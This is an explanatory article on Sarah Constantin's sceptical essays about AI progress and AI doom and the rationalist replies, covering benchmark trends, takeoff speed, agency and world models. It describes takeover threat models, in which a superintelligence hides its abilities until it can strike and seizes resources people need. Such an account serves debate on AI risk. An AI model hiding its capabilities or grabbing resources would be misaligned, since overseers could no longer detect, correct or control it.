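# Sarah Constantin's scepticism about AI progress and AI doom, and the rationalist replies

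## Sarah Constantin and the argument for AI doom

Sarah Constantin is a mathematician and machine-learning practitioner who has published two sceptical essays about artificial intelligence. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) compared how well computers did at games, images, speech and text before and after modern neural networks arrived, and found no evidence that the new methods were leading to general AI any time soon. *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* (April 2023) argued that AI able to pursue goals in the real world was still a long way off. Constantin writes for rationalists, the community around the discussion site LessWrong and related blogs, whose members developed much of the case that advanced AI will end in disaster. Some of them thought the second essay was the best argument against near-term danger they had read. Others replied that it criticised the wrong part of the case. In *Rethinking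 AI* (May 2024), Constantin withdrew the second essay's main argument but kept some of its doubts.

In this debate, "doom" means that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A "doomer" is someone who thinks doom is likely.

Constantin's site lists a mathematics degree from Princeton in 2010 and a Yale doctorate in 2015. The doctorate was in applied harmonic analysis, which breaks complicated signals into simple components. Constantin then worked in data science and machine learning at Palantir, a data-analysis company, at Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which looks for drugs, and at Starsky Robotics, which worked on self-driving trucks. The profile for Constantin's newsletter, *Rough Diamonds*, also lists work on AI-controlled factories at Nanotronics and mentions an older blog, Otium. These jobs are somewhat relevant to the essays, because much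 of Constantin's scepticism concerns the gap between scoring well on a dataset and getting something done in a laboratory or on a factory floor. The 2017 essay also had readers outside the rationalist world. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser's collection of benchmark results for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, lists the essay among its inspirations and sources of data.

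In machine learning, engineers use a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a program until its outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than writing the program's rules themselves. Deep learning does this with neural networks of many layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the results of the one before, and it has dominated AI since about 2012. A language model is a deep-learning system that learns to predict the next word of a text; ChatGPT runs on one. This training doesn't specify any goal in the outside world, and much of the dispute is about whether a system can develop one anyway.

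Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, want.

### The argument in four premises

Rationalists have stated the argument for doom many times and divided it up in different ways. Stripped down, it needs four premises:

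1. People can build AGI, and superintelligence after it, fairly soon.
2. Such a system will pursue goals.
3. By default, its goals will conflict with ours.
4. It will be capable enough to win.

The strongest version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, helped set up. MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction without government intervention at "upward of 90%".

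For the first premise, MIRI's *The Problem* cites the leading AI companies' stated aim of building AI general enough to do anything a human can, and adds that recent progress seems to have brought this within reach. Other versions of the argument need a much weaker premise. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rests on the claim that nobody can be confident superintelligence is more than a decade away, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. One reply argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade starts far below 1%, and that there is little or no evidence to raise it. Constantin had looked for that sort of evidence in 2017.

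The second premise sounds odd at first, since a pocket calculator solves problems without having any goals. A later blogger at The Deep Dish distinguishes calculators and chatbots, which sit idle until a person gives them a task, from agents, which solve problems in pursuit of their own goals. The blogger credits Constantin with the point that agency is what makes humans both powerful and dangerous.

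MIRI gives two reasons to expect a superintelligence to be an agent. The first is commercial, since goal-directed systems are useful and companies are trying to build them. The second, which MIRI considers deeper, is that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". Suppose a system has to get a factory built, but the permits stall, a supplier goes bankrupt and the ground floods. To finish, the system has to detect each obstacle, work out which of its remaining options still lead to a working factory, and take one of them. If it can do that for almost any obstacle, then for practical purposes it has a goal, whether or not anything inside it resembles wanting.

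One argument for the third premise, made in MIRI's *The problem* (2025), is that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, and most of the states of the world it could aim for would be incompatible with human life. So not knowing which goal it will have is no reason to think good and bad outcomes equally likely. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* argues that a competent optimiser with almost any goal other than its developers' would try to control all available resources, including those people need to live. It would do so even if it didn't crave dominance, because resources help with nearly every goal.

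Philosophers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Even if power would help an agent reach its goal, it does not follow that the agent will seek power. A stolen million would help most people get most of what they want, but most people do not steal, because they have other values that stop them. Whether an AI will have such values is the alignment problem again. The counting argument also has a gap, since nobody picks an AI's goals at random from the set of all possible goals. Training shapes them, and customers then choose which systems survive. How much this selection improves safety is one of the questions Constantin listed as open in 2024.

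The usual support for the fourth premise is the idea of an intelligence explosion. *Notes from a talk originally given at my alma mater*, a LessWrong post by someone who spent a PhD on the risk of rogue AI, explains the idea. An AI that can do AI research can find ways to make itself smarter, meaning better able to complete difficult and novel tasks. It then does the research faster and better, and the process may run well past human level. People might not get a chance to respond, because in MIRI's account a superintelligent adversary would hide its abilities and make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively.

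Constantin's objection to this premise is narrower, and she did not withdraw it in 2024. She argues that a mind can master the physical world only by interacting with it. A mind that must run experiments has to wait for the results, however fast it thinks. That looks like a reason to expect AI to win more slowly, but it is a weaker reason to expect it not to win at all.

Since the conclusion needs all four premises, its probability is a product:

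P(doom by this route) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

The four factors have to average about 97% for the product to reach 90%. Someone who gives each of them 70% gets 24%. So a sceptic can lower the estimate a lot by weakening a single premise, although a 24% chance of extinction is still alarming. The product also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to seize power.

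### Which premises Constantin disputed

The 2017 essay is relevant only to the first premise. Constantin concluded from the data available at the time that deep learning had improved narrow AI (systems that each do one kind of task) across many types of problem, and that there was "no empirical evidence" that its algorithms were headed for general AI in the near future. Constantin wrote that whether such algorithms could ever be general-purpose was perhaps a more theoretical question, and the essay did not try to answer it. A reader could therefore agree with the essay and still expect AI doom later, for example in 2060.

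Constantin turned to the second premise in a 2023 essay. *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, a LessWrong post sharing the essay, summarised it as an explanation of why she expected AGI with agency to take more than ten years. The reasons were that current research might not give AI an adequate model of the world, a grasp of cause and effect, or goals that survive a change in its basic concepts.

Constantin and MIRI disagree less directly than they seem to. MIRI's second premise is about superintelligence, while Constantin's doubts were about the language models of 2023 and whatever the same research programme would produce next. One can consistently hold that any superintelligence would pursue goals and that nothing then under construction was on the way to being one. If the 2023 essay's argument succeeds, it postpones the point at which the first premise would come true. The industry could go on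 making more capable and more profitable systems without making the kind of superintelligence that the doom argument is about.

That leaves the third premise unchallenged, which dismayed one commenter in the LessWrong thread. The commenter wrote that Constantin was wrong both to dispute that AGI is near and to concede that alignment is hard. Someone who believed that alignment is very hard and AGI a long way off could still be a "doomer", and the commenter would be one in that case. Constantin later said that the 2023 position included the assumption that anyone insightful enough to build a superintelligence would also see that it was "a catastrophically bad idea", which supports the commenter's reading.

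The commenter has a point, because the argument supports "not soon" much better than "not likely". But a delay would still be valuable, since ten or thirty more years of alignment research could change the odds on the third premise. A person who expects those years can reasonably be calmer than one who does not, though it is hard to be sure of the delay. Another commenter compared the situation to walking towards a cliff in the dark without knowing how far off it is, where it is more sensible to probe for the edge than to assume it is miles away.

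### Sudden or gradual

How fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it largely determines what people can do about the third premise, though it is not itself one of the four. If progress is gradual, researchers can test weaker systems first, governments can see roughly what is coming, and nobody has to get every detail right in advance. If progress is sudden, alignment has to work the first time, on a kind of machine that nobody has been able to practise on.

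Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on a blog in 2008, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Hanson expected a transition like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with one invention building on another over decades or longer. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would carry it to superintelligence in a few hours to a few years. Rationalists call this sudden version "foom". The two held a live debate in June 2011, and LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* points newcomers to the book that MIRI made of the exchange in 2013.

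Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, later took up Hanson's side and turned it into a prediction that could be checked. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano predicted that it would complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. He reasoned that if someone can build an impressive thing today, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and it would already have been worth a lot of money. Even so, Astral Codex Ten notes that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

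Yudkowsky answered that some inventions have no slightly worse version. There was no feeble atomic bomb in the years before the real one. The step from monkey to chimpanzee involved about the same multiplication of neurons as the step from chimpanzee to human, yet only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could release a large unused capacity. AI companies, however, constantly look for useful abilities and would make the gains gradually. This seems a good reply to the chimpanzee example, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's further argument that AI which speeds up AI research changes how fast everything else on the curve happens.

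Measuring progress is also a problem, which Astral Codex Ten illustrates with a toy case. Suppose an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. After four years it is about 8, and perhaps a minor journal reports on it. After six years it is 73, and after seven it is 219. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, yet nearly everything that matters to the rest of the world happens in the seventh year.

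Constantin's 2017 essay is as relevant to this dispute as to the one about dates, because it looked for discontinuities, or jumps in performance well above what the earlier trend predicted. If deep learning had produced a jump in every field it entered, that would have been a reason to distrust AI forecasts that extend past trends. If performance had simply followed the amount of computing power, forecasters could have had some warning by watching hardware budgets. Constantin found jumps in image and speech recognition but none in strategy games or language tasks. Neither result is strong evidence on its own. A jump on an image test may lead nowhere, and the toy case shows that a trend can stay steady through a year of drastic change.

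## The 2017 essay: did deep learning beat the trend?

Constantin published "Performance Trends in AI" in January 2017, ten months after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Constantin plotted the best scores on well-known tasks by year and checked whether they jumped when neural networks arrived. A jump would suggest that the new methods could do something the old ones could not. If the earlier trend continued, deep learning might be mainly a good way of using faster computers.

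### Games, pictures, speech and text

Elo ratings measure a chess program's strength from its results against other rated players. Constantin charted the best programs' ratings, found a roughly straight line apart from one jump in 2008, and attributed the jump to better hardware. The program behind the jump, Rybka, searched through possible moves and replies and used no deep learning. The main deep-learning chess program of the time, Matthew Lai's Giraffe, was rated only 2412, about as good as the programs of the late 1990s.

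Constantin acknowledged that such programs might well improve, and within a year they did. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Ed Felten rated DeepMind's self-taught AlphaZero at perhaps 3500, against about 3400 for Stockfish, the best conventional program on his chart. Whether deep learning produced a jump in chess depends on which programs AlphaZero is compared with. Its lead over Stockfish amounts to about two years of ordinary progress, but it gained more than a thousand points over Giraffe in about the same time.

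AlphaGo played Go much better than its predecessors, but it also used far more hardware and data. Constantin cited the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had argued that the result was not very surprising given the extra resources. Brundage had also plotted the AlphaGo team's own tests, in which each multiplication of the hardware added about as many Elo points as the one before, or fewer.

Researchers score Atari games on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional human tester's score is 1. Programs had already beaten the tester on many games, and the trend looked exponential. But no comparable scores existed from before deep learning, so Constantin called the case ambiguous. The essay also describes a video of a program playing Breakout, in which a bat bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The program had found the best strategy, tunnelling through the wall and hitting the ball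 in behind it. But it moved the bat in erratic jerks instead of placing it where the ball would land, as a player who understood how balls bounce would. Constantin called this "creative" but not "conceptual" learning.

The clear jumps were in images and speech. Accuracy on ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, rose sharply in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's entry won with a deep network. Progress in recognising ordinary conversation had been levelling off until 2011, when researchers combined deep networks with older statistical models and errors fell abruptly. By 2016 Microsoft's system had a word error rate of 6.3% (about one word in sixteen) on Switchboard, a standard set of phone calls.

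Translation was harder to judge. The usual measure, BLEU, scores a translation from 0 to 1 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one. Google's new neural system scored 0.404 from English to French and 0.263 from English to German, while the older systems of 2012 had scored between 0.25 and 0.45 on various language pairs. In one contest, the top score for Arabic to English fell from 0.48 in 2008 to about 0.4 in 2012, which probably reflects the test more than the programs. By BLEU, neural networks had brought no improvement, but human judges rated Google's neural translations 60 to 87% better than the old ones, and Constantin acknowledged that BLEU might measure quality poorly.

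On other language tasks, Constantin found steady progress that owed little to deep learning. Without any neural networks, programs had reached the level of an average US college applicant on SAT analogy questions. Question answering improved sharply around 2006, and the arrival of neural networks in the field in 2014 made no visible difference. The best method for recognising paraphrases was still matrix factorisation, an older technique.

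Constantin accepted that deep learning had caused two discontinuities, and left open whether it had caused others in translation and Atari. Constantin guessed that deep learning might work better on sensory data than on symbols, and called the two jumps the "most suggestive evidence" that the methods might lead to general AI. But Constantin was unsure whether even these jumps were larger than extra processing power would have produced, so the essay's conclusion about general AI was sceptical.

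### The same results on two scales

The essay describes the same results in games in two ways that seem to conflict. It says that exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in Elo, but also that exponential growth in data and computing power produces exponential improvement in performance, or "you get out what you put in".

To get from an Elo rating E to a quantity that behaves like odds, define

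Q = 10^(E/400)

If A plays B, the expected ratio of A's points to B's is Q(A)/Q(B), which equals 10^(d/400), where d is A's rating minus B's. A lead of 100 points gives 10^0.25, or about 1.78 to 1, so A should take 64% of the points. A lead of 400 gives 10 to 1.

Suppose programs gain 50 Elo points a year. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) quotes that figure for chess over four decades, from a 2013 paper by Katja Grace. Each year's program then has odds of 10^(50/400), or 1.33 to 1, against the previous year's. After eight years the lead over the first program is 400 points and the odds are 10 to 1. After sixteen years they are 100 to 1, and after forty years 100,000 to 1. A linear rise in Elo therefore means an exponential rise in the odds.

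Felten made the same observation about chess and argued that Elo was the more natural choice, partly because the US Chess Federation uses evenly spaced classes, each 200 points wide. A reader objected that players can really only be ranked from worse to better, so any numbers attached to the ranking are arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably right for chess, but thought that the error rate was a natural measure for image recognition. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the reader's point about AI as a whole, arguing that no existing measure has steps of equal size, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of "hotter".

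The error rate causes trouble of its own, and it led Constantin to correct the essay. The original text described progress on ImageNet as slowing down. After a reader objected, Constantin added a note at the top conceding that this was wrong, because accuracy cannot pass 100% and gains have to shrink as it gets close. Here is what happens to an imaginary ImageNet program that halves its errors every two years:

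| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy | −log₂(error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | – | 2.32 |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 10 points | 3.32 |
| 4 | 5% | 95% | 5 points | 4.32 |
| 6 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 2.5 points | 5.32 |

The program's accuracy improves by less and less over time, but the negative logarithm of its error rate rises by exactly one unit every two years. Constantin reported a similar pattern in the real ImageNet results, which rise roughly in a straight line on the logarithmic scale from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012.

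Progress on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, slowed even on the logarithmic scale. The essay gives error rates of 0.7 to 0.8% in 1998, 0.4% within five years, 0.23% within fifteen and 0.21% within twenty. The first halving took about five years and the second about fifteen (the essay says twenty, which doesn't fit its own figures). The slowdown may only mean that few researchers still cared about MNIST, or that some of the remaining digits are illegible.

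Chess also has a ceiling, so a chart of chess progress can't rise past perfect play, whatever scale it uses. Felten imagined a player who makes mistakes on 1% of moves in fifty-move games, and so plays about half of those games perfectly. That player would draw those games against a perfect opponent and score at least 25% overall, which means the perfect opponent's Elo rating would be less than 200 points higher. Felten used research on how often the best programs make mistakes to estimate that a perfect player would be rated near 3600.

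Rescaling can turn a straight line into a curve or a plateau into steady progress, but it usually can't remove a large, sudden step. When Constantin changed the scale for ImageNet, the plateau disappeared but the 2012 jump remained. The essay's findings about jumps are therefore more reliable than its remarks about which fields were growing exponentially or levelling off.

### Replies, and the hindsight objection

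Few people seem to have responded to the essay by name, and there is no sign of a LessWrong thread about it from 2017. But Eckersley and Nasser merged its data into their own collection, which also included a test that none of Constantin's charts covered, of whether a single system could solve all the problems that separate systems had already solved. In 2017 they concluded that none could.

Raemon, a LessWrong writer, replied in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)* (2018). Constantin had argued that even programs that could master arbitrary arcade games showed no sign of understanding concepts or thinking deliberately about them. Raemon called this the strongest argument yet seen that AGI was not imminent, but found it "not that reassuring", since at best it pointed to a moderate takeoff beginning a couple of decades later. Raemon also wondered whether AlphaGo Zero, a simpler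 and stronger successor to AlphaGo, would have changed Constantin's mind. In the comments, after another reader argued that most recent progress had been incremental, Raemon partly agreed and said that rereading Constantin had slightly eased the alarm. But Raemon still thought that games, where Constantin had found the fastest improvement, were the domain most relevant to AGI.

Yudkowsky made a more general objection in a 2021 argument with Christiano about sudden and gradual progress, though he was not discussing Constantin. He complained that, looking back, people can always find some chart on which events follow a straight line. Because anyone can try different measures and scales after the event until one fits, a smooth chart of the past is weak evidence that its author would have predicted what happened.

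This applies at least partly to the 2017 essay. Brundage's case that AlphaGo was unsurprising came after AlphaGo, and a forecaster in 2014 would have had to guess how much hardware DeepMind would buy. The essay is less exposed than most such arguments because Constantin also reported the jumps and did not explain them away. Yudkowsky's view that trends may continue or break has the opposite weakness, because almost no outcome could prove it wrong. Christiano pressed for numbers, and the two settled on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the probability at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One event that both men thought unlikely is weak evidence, but it counts against Christiano, who trusted the trend.

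### Language

The essay was most wrong about language. Constantin saw no jump there and suspected that deep learning might have trouble with "concepts and symbols and principles". Five months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, and language became deep learning's greatest success. According to figures OpenAI published in 2020, cited in the LessWrong post *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, transformers beat a three-year-old neural method at English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute.

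The charts didn't foreshadow the advance for two reasons. First, Constantin could only plot tasks with a long enough history, which older methods had had years to master and neural networks had barely attempted. Second, the advance came from general models rather than better specialised programs for analogies or paraphrases. Companies trained one large model to predict text, and it turned out to be able to do all of these tasks and many others. Constantin had looked for data on how well systems carried over from one kind of task to another and found none. The statement that there was no evidence of progress towards general AI was therefore fair in January 2017, but hardly anyone had measured generality by then.

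The essay's best evidence on whether deep learning beat the trend was probably Google's translation system. Its automatic score barely improved, while human judges saw a large improvement. Constantin reported both results and left the question open, which was reasonable, though the human judgments now seem more reliable.

### Do you get out what you put in?

Progress should follow hardware budgets if deep learning only converts computing power into performance, but there was already evidence in 2017 that better algorithms also mattered. Grace's 2013 paper, which AI Impacts summarised a few weeks after Constantin's essay appeared, found that they had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware in several fields, including chess and Go. Constantin also noted that beating the hardware trend would take new algorithms.

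Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two for modern language models. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single capability number, C, to each model and a difficulty number to each benchmark. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. They then described capability as

C = k log F + b

where F is the computing power used in training, k is how much capability extra computing power buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that shared the same training recipe, and got 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A rise of that size is worth as much as multiplying the computing power by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6. So the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

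The result is very uncertain, because their estimate of k rests on three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, which give inconsistent values. The plausible range for the yearly gain runs from a factor of 1, meaning no algorithmic progress, to a factor of 50. The central figure does fit with the older work. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, so a gain of 0.3 units from algorithms alone would be slightly more than half of that.

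*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes the exponential estimates, though it agrees that some important changes, such as training models on human feedback, don't count as "efficiency". The estimates also face a difficulty in principle, because many improvements help only in large training runs, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In a hypothetical example, a new design saves 10% in a small run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. It then makes little sense to divide the gain between the algorithm and the computing power, because neither would have produced it alone. This partly supports Constantin, since deep learning was an old idea that needed fast chips before it worked. But as a forecasting rule, "you get out what you put in" would have led people to expect too little from a fixed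 amount of hardware.

### Trend breaks in 2024 and 2026

Later researchers have repeated Constantin's search for jumps with much better data. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when the frontier's yearly gain rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units, a 1.95-fold increase. Their method also finds breaks in 38% of artificial datasets that contain none, so they recommend using it only to flag cases for a closer look. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* (2026) used a different method and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of its four measures. The best fit had separate trends for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

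The break of 2026 appears in a different measure, pretraining loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. Lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI released this figure for 13 of its models, tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next word or piece grew by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

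Each break shows up in one kind of data, loss or capability scores, but is hard to see in the other. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, because much of o3's improvement came from a later stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the loss curve of the AI company Anthropic and noted that loss does not depend on this later stage, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Most of what happened in 2024 therefore did not show up in the loss data. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two indexes of capability did not, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. METR tentatively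 suggests that models differ in how well they use long outputs. Constantin's trouble with BLEU scores was a small version of the same problem.

The cause of the 2026 break matters more than its size. If AI is now speeding up AI research, the line could get even steeper. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, instead suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so the gains from two years of ordinary human research arrived at once. If so, the line should return towards its earlier slope once the backlog is used up. Results from a few more models should show which explanation is right.

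Evidence from Anthropic can be read in the same two ways. AP (2026) reported in November that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found the company developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace in 2024 and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with the first doubling, because they weren't good enough yet. The second could be the same improvement in training reaching Anthropic a year later.

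## The 2023 essay: what an AI would need to pursue goals

Trend charts measure how well AI systems do what people ask of them. They can't show whether a system would pursue a goal out in the world. Constantin took up that question in "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", published in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI that could take over the world would have to be an agent, meaning that it pursues goals in the real world by reasoning about the consequences of its actions.
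2. An agent needs a world model (an internal representation of how the world works), a grasp of cause and effect, and goals that survive a change in its basic concepts.
3. The methods of 2023, and the research most likely to follow from them, supplied none of these reliably.
4. So nobody yet knew how to build a machine that would pursue goals "coherently and persistently", and AGI with agency was more than ten years away.

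The wording of the ten-year figure comes from the LessWrong user who shared the essay in *[Link] Sarah Constantin*. The figure puts the earliest date in 2033. The fourth step also depends on a view about who would try to build such a machine.

Constantin later described the argument as scepticism that machine learning was about to acquire the "special sauce" of human intelligence, or even whatever makes an animal's intelligence good enough to keep it alive. A passage from the essay, quoted by The Deep Dish, suggests what Constantin meant. Someone repairing a gadget tries all the usual tricks on autopilot without success, then stops, looks at it differently, and sees that one part goes behind another and the front has to come off. Constantin had made much the same complaint in 2017 about the program that played Breakout.

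### Does the danger need an agent?

Constantin's first step is close to true by definition for an AI that takes over on its own initiative, but less obvious for an AI that only writes plans. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, rejected the idea that advanced AI is dangerous because of "something murky about 'agents'" or self-awareness. Bensinger was not responding to Constantin's essay, which came out the same month.

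Bensinger's example is a plan for building a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger argued that if someone picked such a plan at random from all possible written plans, weighted by length, and knew only that it would work, pressing a button to carry it out would very probably kill everyone. A project that hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could be used for many other dangerous things. The plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps for gathering resources and removing threats, and people are both a resource and a threat. On this view, "the danger is in the cognitive work", whoever or whatever does it.

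One reader agreed, but mainly because they expected such plans to look like "run this sketchy Python program". If that program is itself an AI, carrying out the plan means running an agent. Any plan that takes years has a related problem. Whatever carries it out has to get round each new obstacle, like the system in MIRI's factory example, and so behaves much like an agent.

Bensinger's argument is also compatible with much of Constantin's second step. To find a plan that works, a system has to predict the results of actions, which takes a world model and causal knowledge. But it may not need a lasting goal, because it only has to judge the plan once.

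Even if plans alone would be dangerous enough, there are also reasons to think that people will build agents. Grace (2022) lists the usual ones in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* before looking for weaknesses in the case. One is the commercial reason that MIRI also gives. Another is that training may produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody intended. A third is that a slightly goal-directed system may become more so over time. This last idea rests on "coherence arguments", roughly that a system with conflicting preferences will keep undoing its own work and so has something to gain by making them consistent.

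### Agency that waits for a prompt

A LessWrong commenter thought that two pieces by the writer Gwern Branwen answered most of Constantin's objections about agency: a story about an AI, nicknamed Clippy, that takes over the world, and the essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". In the essay, Branwen argues that systems that act will beat systems that only answer questions, partly because they are more useful and partly because they can choose what to compute and what to learn from. The commenter also argued that an AGI need not start with any goal, because it will pursue one as soon as someone gives it a prompt that calls for goal-directed behaviour. Unless that goal happens to be compatible with human survival, the commenter thought, humanity is doomed.

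Another commenter objected that this jumps from "the prompt requires agency" to "the AI has agency". If Constantin was right that the systems of 2023 were incapable of agency, a prompt that required it would get a bad answer. The first commenter replied that the capacity could be latent, and that ChatGPT already acted a little like an agent when asked to make plans or think about adversaries. But they conceded Constantin's point about the systems of 2023, saying that current AIs were "probably incapable of having agency" and that the worry was about later ones.

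Another reply compared a language model to a neuron. A neuron has no goals in the outside world, since it only fires when its inputs stimulate it in the right way, but a brain made of neurons does have goals. By the same reasoning, even if a language model only predicts words, the characters it produces, or a larger system built around it, might still be able to pursue goals. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the training method alone that an AI has no goals, but it doesn't show that any particular system has them.

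### A world model

Constantin gave the example of a chess engine trained on one format for representing the game, which would generally be unable to transfer what it knows to a different format. A person who has learned chess on a wooden board can also play on a screen, or with a friend who calls out the moves, because they understand the game apart from how it is presented. In Constantin's terms, the engine has learned associations within one kind of data, whereas a world model would stay the same when the data look different.

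One commenter answered that it is easy to connect a vision network to a chess engine and have the pair play from pictures of boards. Another pointed out that this makes two AIs joined by code that a human engineer writes, and that the engine still can't read pictures. Someone else was happy to treat specialised models as parts of a brain, and thought any agency would belong to the whole.

Language models can translate between two languages even if their training data contained no direct translations between them. This example got only a sentence in the thread, but it is stronger evidence against Constantin's case. No engineer supplies the link between the two languages, so the model must represent something they share.

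But there was also good evidence for Constantin that month. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gave GPT-4 simple planning puzzles about stacking blocks. It solved about 30%, against 5% for earlier models. When he replaced the familiar names with other words, it solved 3%. A conventional planning program can solve all the puzzles whatever names are used. People would probably do worse on the renamed puzzles too, and without a human score it is hard to judge how much the drop matters. Still, it closely resembles the chess engine's trouble with a new format.

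The commenter who raised latent agency also objected that nobody would be able to tell whether an AI had a world model, because its insides are opaque and no single weight would reveal one, just as nobody can point to the neurons where consciousness is located. If so, people could pass the threshold for dangerous AI without noticing. The objection seemed strong in 2023, but it assumes that the only way to find a world model is to look inside the AI.

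### Cause and effect

Constantin wrote that "agency requires reasoning about the consequences of one's actions", and that this takes causal reasoning, including reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. A commenter illustrated the difficulty with the example of feeling wind and seeing trees sway. It sounds stupid to a person to ask whether the wind moved the trees or the trees made the wind, but the question is hard to answer from observation alone.

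Suppose that the wind blows on 30% of days, and that the trees sway on exactly those days. Then

P(wind | trees sway) = 1, but P(wind | do(trees sway)) = 0.3

where "do" means that someone makes the trees sway by shaking them. The record of past days fits both theories equally well. To tell them apart, you have to shake a tree and notice that no wind follows. An agent needs the second number, since it has to know what its own actions will bring about, and a system that only watches may learn just the first.

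Another commenter doubted that humans have this ability innately, given how hard it is to explain the difference between correlation and causation to someone who doesn't know it. The reply was that people can use a concept without being able to state it, just as they can catch a ball without solving differential equations. The doubter then cited the baseball player Mark Teixeira, who wore mismatched socks because he had once played better in them. This is a fair point about people, but it probably hurts Constantin's argument more than it helps, because if humans can run the world while making mistakes like this about causes, an AI may not need a very good causal sense either.

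The most practical reply was about where the data would come from. One commenter accepted that companies would invest little in robots that learn by acting on the world, but asked why video games wouldn't do instead. A program that plays a game presses buttons and sees what happens, so it produces the kind of data that passive text lacks. Games are cheap, and researchers had already trained many AIs on them. But a game has a small set of rules that somebody wrote, so a player could learn those and nothing about weather or factories. Software development is a better source. When a coding agent changes a line and reruns the tests, it intervenes on a real system, and it can do so millions of times, although it learns only about software that way.

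### Goals that survive new concepts

The researcher Peter de Blanc described the third difficulty in 2011 and called it an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of basic things it thinks the world contains, and its goal has to refer to some of them. If the agent learns that the world is made of different things, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning.

Eighteenth-century physicists, for example, thought of heat as a fluid called caloric, which flowed from hot things to cold ones and was never created or destroyed. Suppose an agent from that time had the goal of maximizing the caloric in a sealed room, and then learned modern physics, in which there is no caloric. Two modern quantities, energy and entropy (roughly, how evenly the energy has spread out), each replace part of the old concept. Pushing a hot brick against a cold one leaves the room's total energy unchanged but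 raises its entropy, so the agent has a reason to do it if it takes "caloric" to mean entropy, but not if it takes it to mean energy. The original goal doesn't specify which, because whoever wrote it didn't know there were two quantities.

De Blanc suggested matching the states of the old model with those of the new one so that the two models behave as similarly as possible, and then carrying the old values over to the new model. This method always gives an answer, but it might not be the one the agent's designers would have wanted.

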